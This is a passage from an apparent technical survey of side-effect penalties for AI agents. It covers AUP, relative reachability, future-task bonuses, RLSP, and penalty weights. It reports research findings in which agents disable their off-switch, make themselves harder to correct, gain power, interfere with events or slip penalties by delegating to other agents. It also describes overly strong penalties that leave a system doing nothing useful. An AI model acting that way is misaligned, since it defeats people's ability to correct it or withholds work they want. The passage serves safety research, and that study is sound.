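The penalty must be divided by the scale because the size of a reward is arbitrary. Doubling every number in a reward function leaves the best policy unchanged but doubles the penalty from 6 to 12. The scale also doubles, from 20 to 40, so the normalised penalty is still 0.3. This normalisation doesn't correct for adding a constant to a reward, which also leaves the best policy unchanged. If the constant raises all six achievable values by 10, the penalty stays at 6 but the scale rises to 50. The normalised penalty then falls from 0.3 to 0.12, although nothing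 about the robot or the vase has changed.

Turner and colleagues offer an alternative that avoids this problem by dividing an action's penalty by the penalty for some mild reference action. *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019) describes a version that Turner had tentatively proposed, in which the reference action signals a device to use a tiny amount of energy and make one paperclip. If making the paperclip changed the achievable values by 0.5 in total, the shortcut would count as 12 paperclips' worth of impact. The added constant disappears from both calculations. The robot would have a reason to make the paperclip look more disruptive than it is, so the proposal also penalises any action the robot expects to have this effect.

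Later versions of AUP normalise differently. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli divide by the number of auxiliary rewards, which gives 6/3 = 2 for the shortcut. Overman and Bayati, whose method adjusts the penalty weight as it runs, don't scale the penalty at all. The same action scores 0.3, 2 or 6 depending on the version, so a penalty weight that suits one version would be wrong for another.

The discount factor also affects the measure. If it is low, the robot's achievable values depend heavily on what is nearby, and Turner and colleagues found that the robot is then penalised substantially just for moving around. In the grid with the box, a discount factor of about 0.996 worked best. Higher discount factors gave worse results because the robot needed more experience to learn the auxiliary Q-values.

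AUP includes relative reachability as a special case. Suppose the designer supplies one auxiliary reward for each state, which equals 1 when the robot reaches that state and 0 otherwise. If the robot can collect each reward only once, each Q-value is the reachability of a state, and counting only the losses gives relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues describe both as value-difference measures, and note that the designer can choose separately which values to track and whether to count gains.

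The designer's true reward probably isn't among the auxiliary rewards, so preserving the agent's ability to earn those protects its ability to earn the true one only if the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve others. Turner said on AXRP that he had only an intuitive case for this correlation when he wrote the first paper: an agent that dies can't achieve either of two goals, while one that becomes faster probably gets better at both. Random auxiliary rewards worked in small grids.

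AUP also measures what the robot can achieve, although the designer cares about what people can achieve. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this with Turner, using the example that a broken vase is bad because its owner can no longer put it on the table. Turner answered that it is hard to define everything a person could do, whereas the robot's actions are already part of the model. He argued that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do what they want, there is a limit to how much they have lost. He accepted that the robot's abilities don't perfectly match a person's, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute.

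Computation grows with the number of auxiliary rewards rather than the number of pairs of states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues used 30 random rewards by default for grids with only dozens of states. Learning Q-values for such rewards would take far too much experience in SafeLife, a set of test environments with billions of states. For SafeLife, Turner and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to compress what the agent sees into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. To prepare the penalty, they used the first 100,000 of five million training steps to collect observations for the network and the next million to learn the Q-values.

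### Why gains count

Turner and colleagues defend penalising a robot for getting better at achieving what people want, though such gains seem good. They argue that people also need to be able to correct the robot if its reward turns out to be wrong. A robot may gain abilities by making itself harder to correct.

Their main example is the off-switch from the previous section. If the auxiliary reward is for staying on, disabling the switch is a gain compared with doing nothing. A measure that counts only losses therefore assigns this action a penalty of 0, while AUP penalises it heavily. In tests by Turner and colleagues and by Krakovna and colleagues, agents penalised only for losses relative to an inaction baseline disabled the switch.

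The same argument applies to acquiring power, defined in this research as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Suppose the delivery robot obtains the keys to the whole building, and its three achievable values double from (10, 6, 4) to (20, 12, 8). A penalty that counts only losses is 0, because the robot has lost nothing. If the penalty also counts gains, its normalised value is 20/20 = 1, more than three times the penalty for breaking the vase.

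In a comment on Barnett's post, Turner gave the example of a stolen television. The thief could easily give it back, but the owner may not be able to make him. Similarly, a robot that takes control of something might still be able to use it as people want, while people lose the ability to make the robot do so. Turner described the purpose of AUP as designing an agent that achieves its goal without acting to gain or lose power.

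However, Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes more than penalising losses would. For instance, a robot that repairs a lift can then reach every floor, so it becomes better at achieving almost any goal in the building and is penalised for each of these gains. A measure that counted only losses would not penalise the repair. The designer therefore has to choose between making the robot easier to correct and leaving it freer to improve things.

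Gains can also hide losses. If a robot breaks a vase while acquiring a kiln and some clay, it may be as able as ever to put a vase on the table. Naiff and Goel make the general point about reachability that a sufficiently powerful agent has enough options to do something drastic and still achieve its goals. AUP adds up absolute changes, so a gain for one auxiliary reward can't cancel a loss for another, but gains and losses can still cancel within a single reward. The kiln would then have to register as a gain for another reward, such as one for making pots.

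### Preserving future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from the reason that side effects matter, which is that people may want the robot to do something else afterwards in the same place. If it breaks the vase on its way to the door, it can't later put flowers in the vase. Their method gives the robot a bonus for keeping such later tasks achievable:

Bonus(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

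Here F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, and β sets how much the next task matters compared with the current one. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the robot would need to complete task i from state s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has finished and 1 − γ otherwise, because the current task is assumed to have a 1 − γ chance of ending at any step. In the paper, each task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. Krakovna and colleagues argue that these simple tasks account for more complicated ones, because a robot that leaves two vases intact can also do a task that requires both.

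In this form, the bonus gives the robot a strong reason to interfere. Suppose a world has two states, such as sushi on the belt and an empty plate. It moves from the first to the second unless the robot prevents it, and it can't move back, so the robot can reach both states only from the first. The paper shows that the robot does better by blocking the change whenever F(1) > (1 − γ) × F(2). If γ is 0.9, it takes the sushi away from the customer unless people are at least ten times as likely to want the empty plate.

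Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive with a baseline, an imagined reference robot that does nothing for as long as the actual robot has been working. Both robots then attempt the same future task from wherever they are, and the reward comes only when both have finished. If the actual robot needs n steps and the reference robot needs m, the task is worth γ raised to the larger of n and m. The table shows some examples with γ = 0.9.

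| Future task | Reference robot | Actual robot | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the vase, which is intact | 2 steps | 3 steps | 0.73 |
| Use the vase, which the robot has broken | 2 steps | Never | 0 |
| Use the vase, which the robot has brought closer | 2 steps | 1 step | 0.81 |
| Move the sushi, which the robot took from the customer | Never | 1 step | 0 |

In the last row, the reference robot let the customer eat the sushi, so it can never complete the task. The actual robot therefore earns nothing for having kept the sushi. The baseline removes the reward for every task that would have become impossible anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere.

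A task's value can't exceed γ^m, the value set by the reference robot. A robot that also does nothing is always in the same state as the reference robot, so it gets exactly γ^m for every task. No other policy can earn a larger bonus, so the bonus meets the definition of having no interference incentive.

This proof holds only if the same actions always have the same results. Suppose a passer-by has a 10% chance of knocking over the vase, independently for each of the two robots. If the actual robot does nothing, both vases survive with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it stops the passer-by, the probability rises to 0.9. Ignoring the time this takes, the robot gains by interfering. In a simulator, the designer could remove this incentive by replaying the same random events for both robots, as described earlier.

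"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" shows that, in deterministic environments, the future-task method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline. If a state is m steps from the baseline state and n steps from the current state, the loss in relative reachability is γ^m minus the smaller of γ^n and γ^m. The second term is the value of the future task, so maximising the bonus is the same as minimising the penalty. The future-task method therefore ignores gains in reachability and doesn't discourage the robot from acquiring power. It should also fail the off-switch test, as relative reachability does.

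The main advantage of the new version is that a designer can understand and adjust it, because a list of likely future tasks is easier to think about than a set of weights on states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to learn how likely each task is. A robot in a flower shop could then give more weight to tasks that involve vases.

The exact method still requires a lot of computation, and it ran out of memory on a small puzzle with three boxes and three coins. To reduce the computation, Krakovna and colleagues sampled ten future tasks at a time and trained a neural network to estimate the value of any goal from any starting state. They drew the goals from a stored set of a hundred states that the robot had encountered. This approximation could handle the three-box puzzle, but it avoided side effects less reliably than the exact method on the puzzles that both could handle.

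### Requirements and blind spots

The choice between measures depends partly on what the designer can supply besides a prediction model.

| Measure | What the designer supplies | Main computing cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | A list of features and their units | Predicting each feature | Anything missing from the list; whether a change is permanent |
| Relative reachability | A set of states, and perhaps weights | Every pair of states, unless the designer uses a sample | Gains in power; harm done on the way to a state |
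| AUP | Auxiliary rewards and a scale | One Q-function for each auxiliary reward | Effects that no auxiliary reward registers; gains and losses that cancel |
| Future-task method | Probabilities for later tasks | The value of every task from every state, unless the designer uses a sample | Gains in power; interference in worlds with chance events |

Relative reachability and the future-task method suit small worlds where the main danger is permanent damage. AUP is the better candidate if the robot might resist correction, and it needs less computation in large worlds, provided that a few auxiliary rewards adequately represent the rest.

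The last three measures still depend on how the designer describes the world. A state is one such description, so if the designer's states don't record whether the vase is broken, breaking it can't make any state less reachable. If they record every scratch on the floor, most states will differ only in scratches. Auxiliary rewards and future tasks depend on the same descriptions. All three measures still improve on feature distance, because they reflect what an effect prevents and don't depend on the choice of units.

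They also share the weakness Filan raised about AUP, because all three measure the robot's abilities. A robot that locks the kitchen cupboards and keeps the key can still use everything inside, so it may receive only a small penalty for shutting out the family. Another known weakness is that a robot may escape such a measure by delegating work to another agent.

Overman and Bayati drop the requirement that the values describe the robot's abilities. Their penalty has the same form as AUP's, but each overseer can be any function that scores an action, rather than a Q-function. This makes the measure usable for AI agents whose surroundings nobody can write down as a list of states, and the designer no longer has to calculate what the agent could achieve. However, the penalty depends on what the overseers' scores capture. If they all give a harmful action the same score as the baseline action,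 the agent receives no penalty, and if they all score an action as much safer than the baseline, the agent is penalised for the improvement.

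## What a penalty assumes about human preferences

Penalising deviation from a baseline assumes that people mind changes nobody asked for often enough to discourage such changes in general. Amodei and colleagues guessed that this was true on average. Shah and colleagues gave a fuller reason for it, and built an algorithm that uses the same reason to work out which changes people would mind.

### Why most changes are for the worse

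Before a robot arrives in a house, the people living there have put the vase where they wanted it and taken care not to walk into it. The state of the house reflects their preferences, including many they would never think to mention. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) point out in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that chores are changes people want made to their house, but most possible changes are undesirable.

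For example, ten books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 different orders, only one of which is alphabetical. Swapping any two books does no harm if they were in a random order, but if the owner has sorted them, the swap undoes that work.

Shah and colleagues argue that inaction is an appealing baseline because action is more likely than inaction to ruin an arrangement that suits people. Lindner and colleagues describe a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation of the environment part of the reward. It is coarse because it treats the present state as good without capturing why, so it can't distinguish the vase, which Alice wants to keep, from the dust on it, which she hasn't got round to removing.

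An impact penalty assumes that people have already arranged everything to their liking, apart from whatever the task covers. The task must be an exception, because Alice gives it to the robot when she wants something to change.

### Where the premise fails

When a house is on fire, its current state no longer reflects the choices of the owners who arranged its rooms. If the robot's task is to fetch a parcel, a penalty with an inaction baseline counts putting out the fire as a large deviation, because the house would have burned down if the robot did nothing.

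Neglect can gradually make the state of the world a poor guide to what people want. A house may be dirty because its owner is too ill to clean it, and a river may be polluted because the people who live beside it can't afford to restore it. Both states show what people were able to do, which may be far from what they wanted.

An unjust arrangement may suit some people. A public building with steps and no ramp reflects the preferences of the people who designed it, and a robot that preserves the entrance as it is also preserves a barrier for people in wheelchairs. Shah has acknowledged this kind of limitation in his own method, which assumes that a single person shaped the environment, when billions of people with different preferences shape the real world.

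An impact penalty assumes only that the present state suits people, for whatever reason. An algorithm that infers preferences from the present state also requires that people's actions explain that state. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people did not put there. Changing the atmosphere would be a disaster because people evolved to breathe it. A general penalty would protect it, but the algorithm would not infer that people want it preserved. Distant quasars, another example from Shah and colleagues, provide no evidence about preferences because nobody could have changed them.

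### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system uses someone's behaviour to infer the reward they seem to be pursuing. Normally the system observes that behaviour directly, but RLSP uses only a snapshot of the world at the moment the robot starts work.

The designer supplies a model of how the world responds to actions, a list of features such as the number of broken vases, and an estimate of T, the number of steps Alice has been acting. The algorithm assumes that her reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = θ · f(s), where θ contains one weight for each feature. It then searches for the weights.

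1. Start with a guess at θ.
2. Work out how Alice would behave if those were her weights. The algorithm assumes that she takes action a in state s with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where Q is the total reward she can expect and V makes the probabilities add up to 1. She chooses almost at random between actions of similar value, but nearly always avoids an action that is much worse than the others.
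3. Simulate the past. Consider every course of events over the last T steps that ends in the observed state s₀, and add up their probabilities. The total, p(s₀ | θ), is the chance that someone with these weights would have left the world as the robot found it.
4. Adjust the weights to raise that chance. For each possible past, the algorithm calculates which adjustment would make that past more likely. It then averages the adjustments, giving more influence to pasts that are more probable given s₀ and the current weights.
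5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights settle. A prior belief that weights are usually close to zero stops them from growing without evidence.

A simplified calculation shows why an intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose she crossed the room once, and the direct route through the vase was worth 1 unit more to her than the detour, before counting any penalty p that she attaches to breaking it. By the formula in step 2, her chance of taking the detour is 1/(1 + e^(1−p)). That is 0.27 if she doesn't care about the vase (p = 0) and 0.88 if p = 3, so an intact vase is about 3.3 times as likely in the second case. If she crossed ten times and chose independently each time, it is more than 100,000 times as likely.

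The carpets in Alice's room are much weaker evidence of her preferences, because the room would look the same whether she walked over them or around them. A penalty on change doesn't take into account that vases are easy to break, or that Alice must have taken some trouble to keep hers whole.

### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five grid environments against a robot that maximised only the specified reward and two robots with impact penalties. One penalty measured distance from the features of the starting state, and the other was relative reachability with an inaction baseline. RLSP was given information about where Alice had started.

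| Environment | Specified reward only | Feature distance | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the direct path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to collect | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, train included in the reward | Succeeds | Succeeds at a low penalty weight | Succeeds at a low penalty weight | Succeeds |
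| Batteries, train left out of the reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the feature-distance penalty broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP gave no weight to the train's location, because the location didn't help explain the state of the room, but it did infer that Alice would mind a broken train.

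The specified reward in the orchard was zero. Alice had started with an empty basket, and it held two apples when the robot found it. The robot using RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket and picked more. Neither of the robots with an impact penalty picked any, because a penalty can only discourage actions.

The battery test is the best evidence that inference can permit a useful side effect. The train stops unless somebody gives it a fresh battery every ten steps, and nobody replaces the used ones. Alice began with two batteries, and the robot found one left and the train running. In the harder version, the specified reward was only for standing at the purple door. Both penalties treated using up the battery as damage, so the penalised robots let the train stop. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and its robot left the door just long enough to deliver the battery.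 It also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries, because disliking batteries would explain the missing one almost as well as wanting the train to run. The mistake did no harm here, but it might have in a room where someone needed the batteries for a torch.

RLSP failed when the vase stood well away from Alice's route and directly in the robot's way. Alice would never have come near the vase, so it would be intact whether she cared about it or not. RLSP therefore gave it a weight close to zero, and the robot broke it on the way to the door. Both impact penalties protected the vase because they don't depend on what Alice had a chance to break.

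The failure disappeared when the researchers gave RLSP a uniform distribution over all states in place of Alice's known starting point. Some of the simulated pasts then began at the purple door, where her shortest route would have gone through the vase. The intact vase was now evidence that she cared about it, and the robot avoided it. This remedy only helps with objects that Alice might plausibly have damaged from some starting point.

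RLSP's results also depend on the estimate of T. If the estimate is too low, RLSP assumes Alice had little time to reveal her preferences, so the inferred reward is uncertain. If it is too high, RLSP still learns what to leave alone, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoids breaking it. But it gets worse at inferring tasks, because someone who picked only two apples in a hundred steps can't have wanted them much.

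The researchers designed these small worlds to show the properties of their method, and people had acted in all of them. Shah did not expect RLSP to work in the grids that Krakovna and colleagues built for relative reachability, where nobody had arranged anything before the robot arrived. He considered this a fault of the grids, because people have already arranged things in real houses. A measure intended for every possible environment ought to work whether or not people have acted there before.

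### The pull towards doing nothing

Shah and colleagues warn that the inferred reward on its own is likely to favour inaction. RLSP assumes that Alice was steering towards the state the robot found, so that state will probably score highest. If the robot has the option of doing nothing, it does best by taking it. The researchers therefore added the specified reward:

θ_final = θ_Alice + w × θ_spec

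The weight λ multiplies the specified reward here, so a higher value makes the robot more willing to change things. The results in the table depend on how this trade-off was tuned for each method, including the penalties.

The two rewards will usually conflict, because the inferred one favours the status quo and the specified one favours changing it. The researchers also tried using the specified reward as the prior belief about what Alice wants, then updating it on the state of the room. They point out that nobody would realistically hold this prior, although the method looks more principled. Alice gives the robot a task because the world is not yet as the task requires, so her instructions will differ predictably from what she has been pursuing herself. In their tests, the two ways of combining the rewards performed about equally well.

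They suggest it would be better to split Alice's reward into her own errand and the rules she follows on every errand. The robot would then adopt her rule about vases but not her wish to reach the black door. One way to separate the two is to compare several people, who would have different errands but the same rules. A single room that one person had occupied would not provide enough information to do this.

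RLSP also depends on an accurate model of the world. Shah describes a robot that can tell dusty vases from clean ones but doesn't know that dust settles by itself. It would conclude that Alice had made her vase dusty on purpose. The assumption that she had finished her plans when the robot arrived can also mislead it. If it arrives the day before she moves house, it may infer that she likes living among cardboard boxes.

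A follow-up removed the need to write the features by hand and list every state. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) describes an algorithm that taught a simulated cheetah to balance on its front leg from a single state in which it was already balancing. An earlier method needed 750 human comparisons of video clips to train such a cheetah to run. The result shows that one state can contain a lot of information about a skill. It is weaker evidence about side effects, because the balancing pose shows the desired behaviour directly, while an intact vase in the corner of a photograph is only indirect evidence of what a robot should avoid.

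### The bucket and the chemical plant

RLSP is not value-agnostic, since it is designed to learn what Alice wants. Two examples show what a measure can miss without this information.

Stuart Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019) describes a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the edge, and its mix of salts differs slightly from the pool's. The fastest route takes the robot through the bucket, tipping the water into the pool. Whether the robot can undo this depends on what people care about. If they want a certain quantity of water, the robot can quickly refill the bucket. If they need the same balance of salts, restoring it takes a lot of careful work, and if they want the same molecules, nobody can recover them.

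Armstrong then considers three cases, in which the bucket contains ordinary water, water carefully balanced for an industrial process, or water from the last bath a woman's beloved husband took before he died. The robot should be free to spill the ordinary water but should go round the other two.

Armstrong argues against having the robot always go round the bucket. He says a rule against anything that might be a large, irreversible loss on some set of values would forbid doing anything at all, because almost every action permanently rules out some possibilities. Sometimes the robot should kick the bucket rather than go round it, and he argues that the measure has to include some information about human preferences to tell when.

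The industrial water is a weaker case for this conclusion than the bath water. Donald Hobson, who commented on the post, imagined that the water would later go into a nuclear reactor that explodes if the salts are wrong. A robot that simulated the future would predict very different physical outcomes from spilling this water and spilling ordinary water, without knowing what anyone values. Attainable utility preservation might also penalise the spill, since an expensive mixture takes more effort to recreate for any goal that needs it. Neither argument applies to the bath water, because no machine depends on it, its composition is unremarkable, and the robot could make a perfect copy that would be worthless to the widow.

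In the plant that Lindner and colleagues describe, a system earns reward in proportion to how much of a chemical it produces. The designer penalises the mass of waste released, compared with a baseline in which the plant is idle. Some waste is harmless, such as oxygen, and some is toxic, but the penalty depends only on its mass. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Option | Reward for production | Waste | Score |
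|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | None | 0 |
| Reaction A | 10 | 2 tonnes, toxic | 10 − 2λ |
| Reaction B | 10 | 6 tonnes, oxygen | 10 − 6λ |

The system ranks Reaction A above the harmless Reaction B for every positive λ. It also ranks Reaction A above shutting down until λ reaches 5, after which the plant stands idle. A designer who noticed toxic waste and raised λ would therefore see no improvement until production stopped.

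Counting only toxic waste would solve the problem, because Reaction B would then score 10 at any weight. But somebody has to specify which substances are toxic, and to whom. That information is easy to find in a chemistry handbook in this case, but no similar reference exists for the bath water.

### Welcome side effects

A measure without information about preferences also penalises improvements. Lindner and colleagues suppose that the same plant discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no extra cost. It should do so, but the penalty discourages it. They concede that such lucky discoveries may be rare, but argue that designers should still take them into account.

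How much this matters depends on the purpose of the penalty. A designer who wants to rule out catastrophe may accept losing a few unexpected benefits, especially since people can add carbon removal to the plant's task once they know about it. In everyday work, such losses are more frequent and harder to notice. In the battery test, the penalised robots let a train stop even though its owner wanted it to keep running, and the designer would have had to think of the train in advance to prevent this.

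Weighting different kinds of change could let a penalty permit the good ones, and measures such as attainable utility preservation can already include such weights. However, as Lindner and colleagues point out, choosing the weights well requires describing what people want in every situation the system might meet, and impact penalties were meant to spare the designer that task.

### How much should a penalty know?

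In a 2018 list of criteria for judging impact measures, Alexander Turner argued that a measure should be value-agnostic. People need an impact penalty most if attempts to teach a system human values fail. If the penalty relies on learned values, it may fail then too, for the same reason. He also argued that a fully reliable measure of good and bad change would already solve the larger problem, since a system could pursue the good changes and avoid the bad. He accepted that a measure might rely on a roughly correct picture of what people want, but any error in the picture would become an error in the measure.

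Turner later added a note to the list saying that he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures, but he did not adopt Armstrong's position. In their exchange about the bucket, he agreed that a system would find it very hard to work out from observing the world what counts as a small effect on people. He said that attainable utility preservation was only ever meant to stop the system from taking power away from people. On this view, the measure may fail to prevent a sad accident like the spilled bath water, but the disaster to avoid is a system that nobody can correct afterwards.

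This is a reasonable defence of the measure as protection against catastrophe. But it narrows the claim, because the bucket example is still a problem for a designer who wants to prevent ordinary damage.

Krakovna said on AXRP that an impact measure that is both value-agnostic and useful is "probably not possible", and that she didn't consider this very important. Designers can include preferences in how they describe the world, in the weights they give to different options, or both. In her reply to Armstrong, she asked only that an impact measure need less information about preferences than a system that learns human values in general. The penalty weight can supply some of that information. If the robot is crossing the pool to put out a fire, a low weight makes it treat the fire as more important than the bucket.

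Armstrong agreed with this standard. He thinks a measure needs some information about human preferences because of cases like the bucket. He thinks it does not need all of it, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. For example, two neighbours may disagree about religion and politics but both object to a robot that floods the street.

Even a designer who tries to leave values out has to choose how to describe the world, such as whether to record salt levels, and this choice favours some preferences over others. Krakovna similarly argued that attainable utility preservation may give the same results under any description that captures everything people care about. But without information about what people care about, nobody can check that the robot is using such a description.

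The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much preference information to include and where to get it. Turner's warning applies most strongly if the penalty and the main reward come from the same learned model of human values. It applies less to a short list of toxic chemicals that a person has written and checked. Krakovna told AXRP that she was unsure whether a measure with preference information would be easier to build than general value learning. She thought keeping the penalty as a separate part of the reward might help, because people could then inspect it more easily.

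RLSP can allow changes that people want, but Shah does not offer it as protection against catastrophe, and he advises against letting a powerful system maximise the reward it infers. He also argues that value-agnosticism conflicts with the aims of preventing every catastrophe and keeping the system useful, a conflict that depends largely on the penalty weight.

### Holding everything else fixed

The arguments so far concern what people probably want. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a result that holds whether or not the world already suits people.

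In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising at once. The person can describe only some of the attributes to a robot, which then raises its proxy utility, a score based on those attributes alone, as high as it can. Because the unmentioned attributes don't affect this score, the robot moves resources away from them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum.

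Their main theorem gives two conditions under which this must leave the person worse off. States of the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the person's utility drops below any given level, whichever attributes the robot was told about and however it optimises them.

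The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system's reward includes only revenue and engagement. The table applies these formulas to an invented starting point, with a minimum of zero for each attribute.

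| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Unrestricted system | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Diversity and well-being held fixed | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The unrestricted system may do good at first, as it moves resources to where they are scarce, but it continues until it has done net harm. The third row applies the result relevant to impact penalties, which is that if the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. This is because the proxy and the true utility are the same function when the other attributes stay at their starting values.

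The guarantee is an improvement on the starting point, so it doesn't require people to have arranged the world well, and it applies to a neglected house as much as to a tidy one. In a neglected house, though, the robot forgoes more by leaving everything else alone. The restriction can also leave a system with nothing to do. If the starting values had been 1, 1, 7 and 7, the squares would already add up to 100, and the system couldn't raise revenue and engagement without taking from the other two.

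The theorem needs strong assumptions. The proxy must value the mentioned attributes correctly, given the state of everything else. Only the robot changes the world, so the model excludes events such as a fire spreading on its own. The robot must also hold fixed a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this a difficult problem, and expect that methods that restrict change in general will remain hard to make robust. An impact penalty is also weaker than the restriction in the proof, because the robot may still change those attributes if the reward outweighs the penalty.

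Holding attributes fixed does not by itself lead to the best outcome, and in the table the result is half a unit short. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular human input can close the gap, under further assumptions about the shape of the utility function and the resource limit. In each round, the person lets the robot trade off only the attributes where a little more spending would currently add the most and the least utility, with the rest held fixed. At the start of the example, spending a little more on revenue adds three times as much utility as spending the same amount on diversity, so the robot would shift resources from diversity to revenue. The person has to judge correctly in every round which attributes matter most, and has to remain able to change the robot's instructions. By the end, they have supplied much of the preference information that a value-agnostic penalty was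 supposed to make unnecessary.

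## Setting the penalty weight, and why strong penalties leave a system inert

In the delivery example, the designer wants the robot to take the detour, which harms nothing. The deviation measure determines whether any penalty weight λ achieves this.

With the discriminating measure, waiting scores 0, the detour scores 8 − 2λ and the shortcut scores 10 − 6λ. The detour beats the shortcut if λ is above 0.5 and beats waiting if λ is below 4, so the detour scores highest at any weight between 0.5 and 4.

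With the crude measure, the detour scores 8 − 5λ and the shortcut still scores 10 − 6λ. The detour beats the shortcut only if λ is above 2 and beats waiting only if λ is below 1.6, so no weight makes the robot choose it. The robot breaks the vase if λ is below about 1.67 and waits if λ is above that.

| λ | Choice with the discriminating measure | Choice with the crude measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Shortcut (scores 8.5) | Shortcut (scores 8.5) |
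| 1 | Detour (6) | Shortcut (4) |
| 1.6 | Detour (4.8) | Shortcut (0.4) |
| 1.8 | Detour (4.4) | Wait (0) |
| 3 | Detour (2) | Wait (0) |
| 5 | Wait (0) | Wait (0) |

### The usable range

The same calculation works for any choice between a harmless option, a harmful one and a default that scores 0. Suppose the harmful option has both the higher reward r and the larger deviation d. The robot picks the harmless option if

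(r_harmful − r_harmless) / (d_harmful − d_harmless) < λ < r_harmless / d_harmless

The lower limit is the weight at which the extra reward for doing harm stops being worth the extra penalty. The upper limit is the weight at which the harmless option stops being worth doing at all. Rearranging the two limits shows that there is room between them only if

r_harmless / d_harmless > r_harmful / d_harmful

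The harmless option has to earn more reward per unit of deviation than the harmful one. With the discriminating measure, the detour earns 4 per unit and the shortcut about 1.67. With the crude measure, the detour earns only 1.6, just less than the shortcut. If the crude measure had scored the shortcut at 6.5 instead of 6, the system would have chosen the detour at weights between about 1.33 and 1.6.

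The chemical plant in the previous section also fails this test, because the toxic reaction earned three times as much per tonne of waste as the harmless one.

The units of the measure affect where the range lies but not whether it exists. Doubling every deviation in the delivery example moves the range from 0.5–4 to 0.25–2, and the top is still eight times the bottom.

A single weight also has to suit every situation the robot faces. Suppose the robot sometimes carries urgent medicine, and the rewards for these trips are ten times as high. The usable range for medicine is 5 to 40, which doesn't overlap with the range for ordinary parcels. At a weight of 1, the robot breaks vases whenever it carries medicine, and at a weight of 10 it doesn't deliver ordinary parcels.

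Lindner and colleagues suggest thinking of λ as a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for optimising something subject to a limit. The designer might want the robot to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its deviation below a certain level. For a suitable λ, maximising the penalised reward gives the same answer, so the designer can express the limit through λ.

However, a suitable λ may not exist when the robot has only a few separate options. With the crude measure, no λ makes the robot take the detour, but a limit of 5.5 on the deviation of each delivery would, because it rules out the shortcut. Limiting the average deviation to 5.5 would not work, because the robot could take the shortcut on eleven deliveries out of twelve and wait on the other. Its average deviation would then be 5.5 and its average reward about 9.2, compared with 8 for the detour.

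### The inertness threshold

Overman and Bayati prove that a high enough weight makes the default action win everywhere. Let U(s, a) be the score that the agent gives to action a in state s before any penalty, let a₀ be the default action, and let Δ(s, a) be the penalty for a before weighting. The threshold is the largest ratio of utility gain to penalty:

λ̄ = max over s and a ≠ a₀ of [U(s, a) − U(s, a₀)] / Δ(s, a)

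If no action improves on the default, the threshold is 0. The proof is that the default has no penalty, so an action beats it only if its gain in utility is greater than λΔ(s, a). No action's gain is that large once λ reaches λ̄. In the delivery example, the detour sets the threshold at 4 with the discriminating measure, and the shortcut sets it at about 1.67 with the crude one.

The result requires a finite number of states and actions, and a positive penalty for every action except the default. If a rewarding action had no penalty, the agent would prefer it to the default at any weight. λ̄ must be high enough to deter the most tempting action in any state, so the agent may stop doing useful work in most states at much lower weights.

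Overman and Bayati's method relies on inertness, because the agent must retreat to a safe default when λ is high. They also give a weight that is enough to prevent harm without necessarily stopping all work. If B is the most that any action gains over the default, and κ is the smallest penalty for any harmful action, then no harmful action can beat the default once λ is at least B/κ. For the delivery robot this is 10/6, or about 1.67, with either measure. Weights between 1.67 and the inertness threshold of 4 prevent harm and still let the robot work under the discriminating measure, but the crude measure has no such range.

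Errors in the measure can close this gap. Overman and Bayati show that their penalty can be wrong by up to twice the total error in the overseers' scores. With a total error of 1, the detour's measured deviation could rise from 2 to 4 and the shortcut's could fall from 6 to 4. The robot would then break the vase at weights below 2.5 and wait at higher ones, even though the error-free measure had a wide range of usable weights.

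### What shrinks the range

Chaotic environments, like the close election in Armstrong and Levinstein's example, narrow the range of workable penalty weights. Lindner and colleagues argue that a system in such an environment will act only when the weight is so low that the penalty may not prevent harm.

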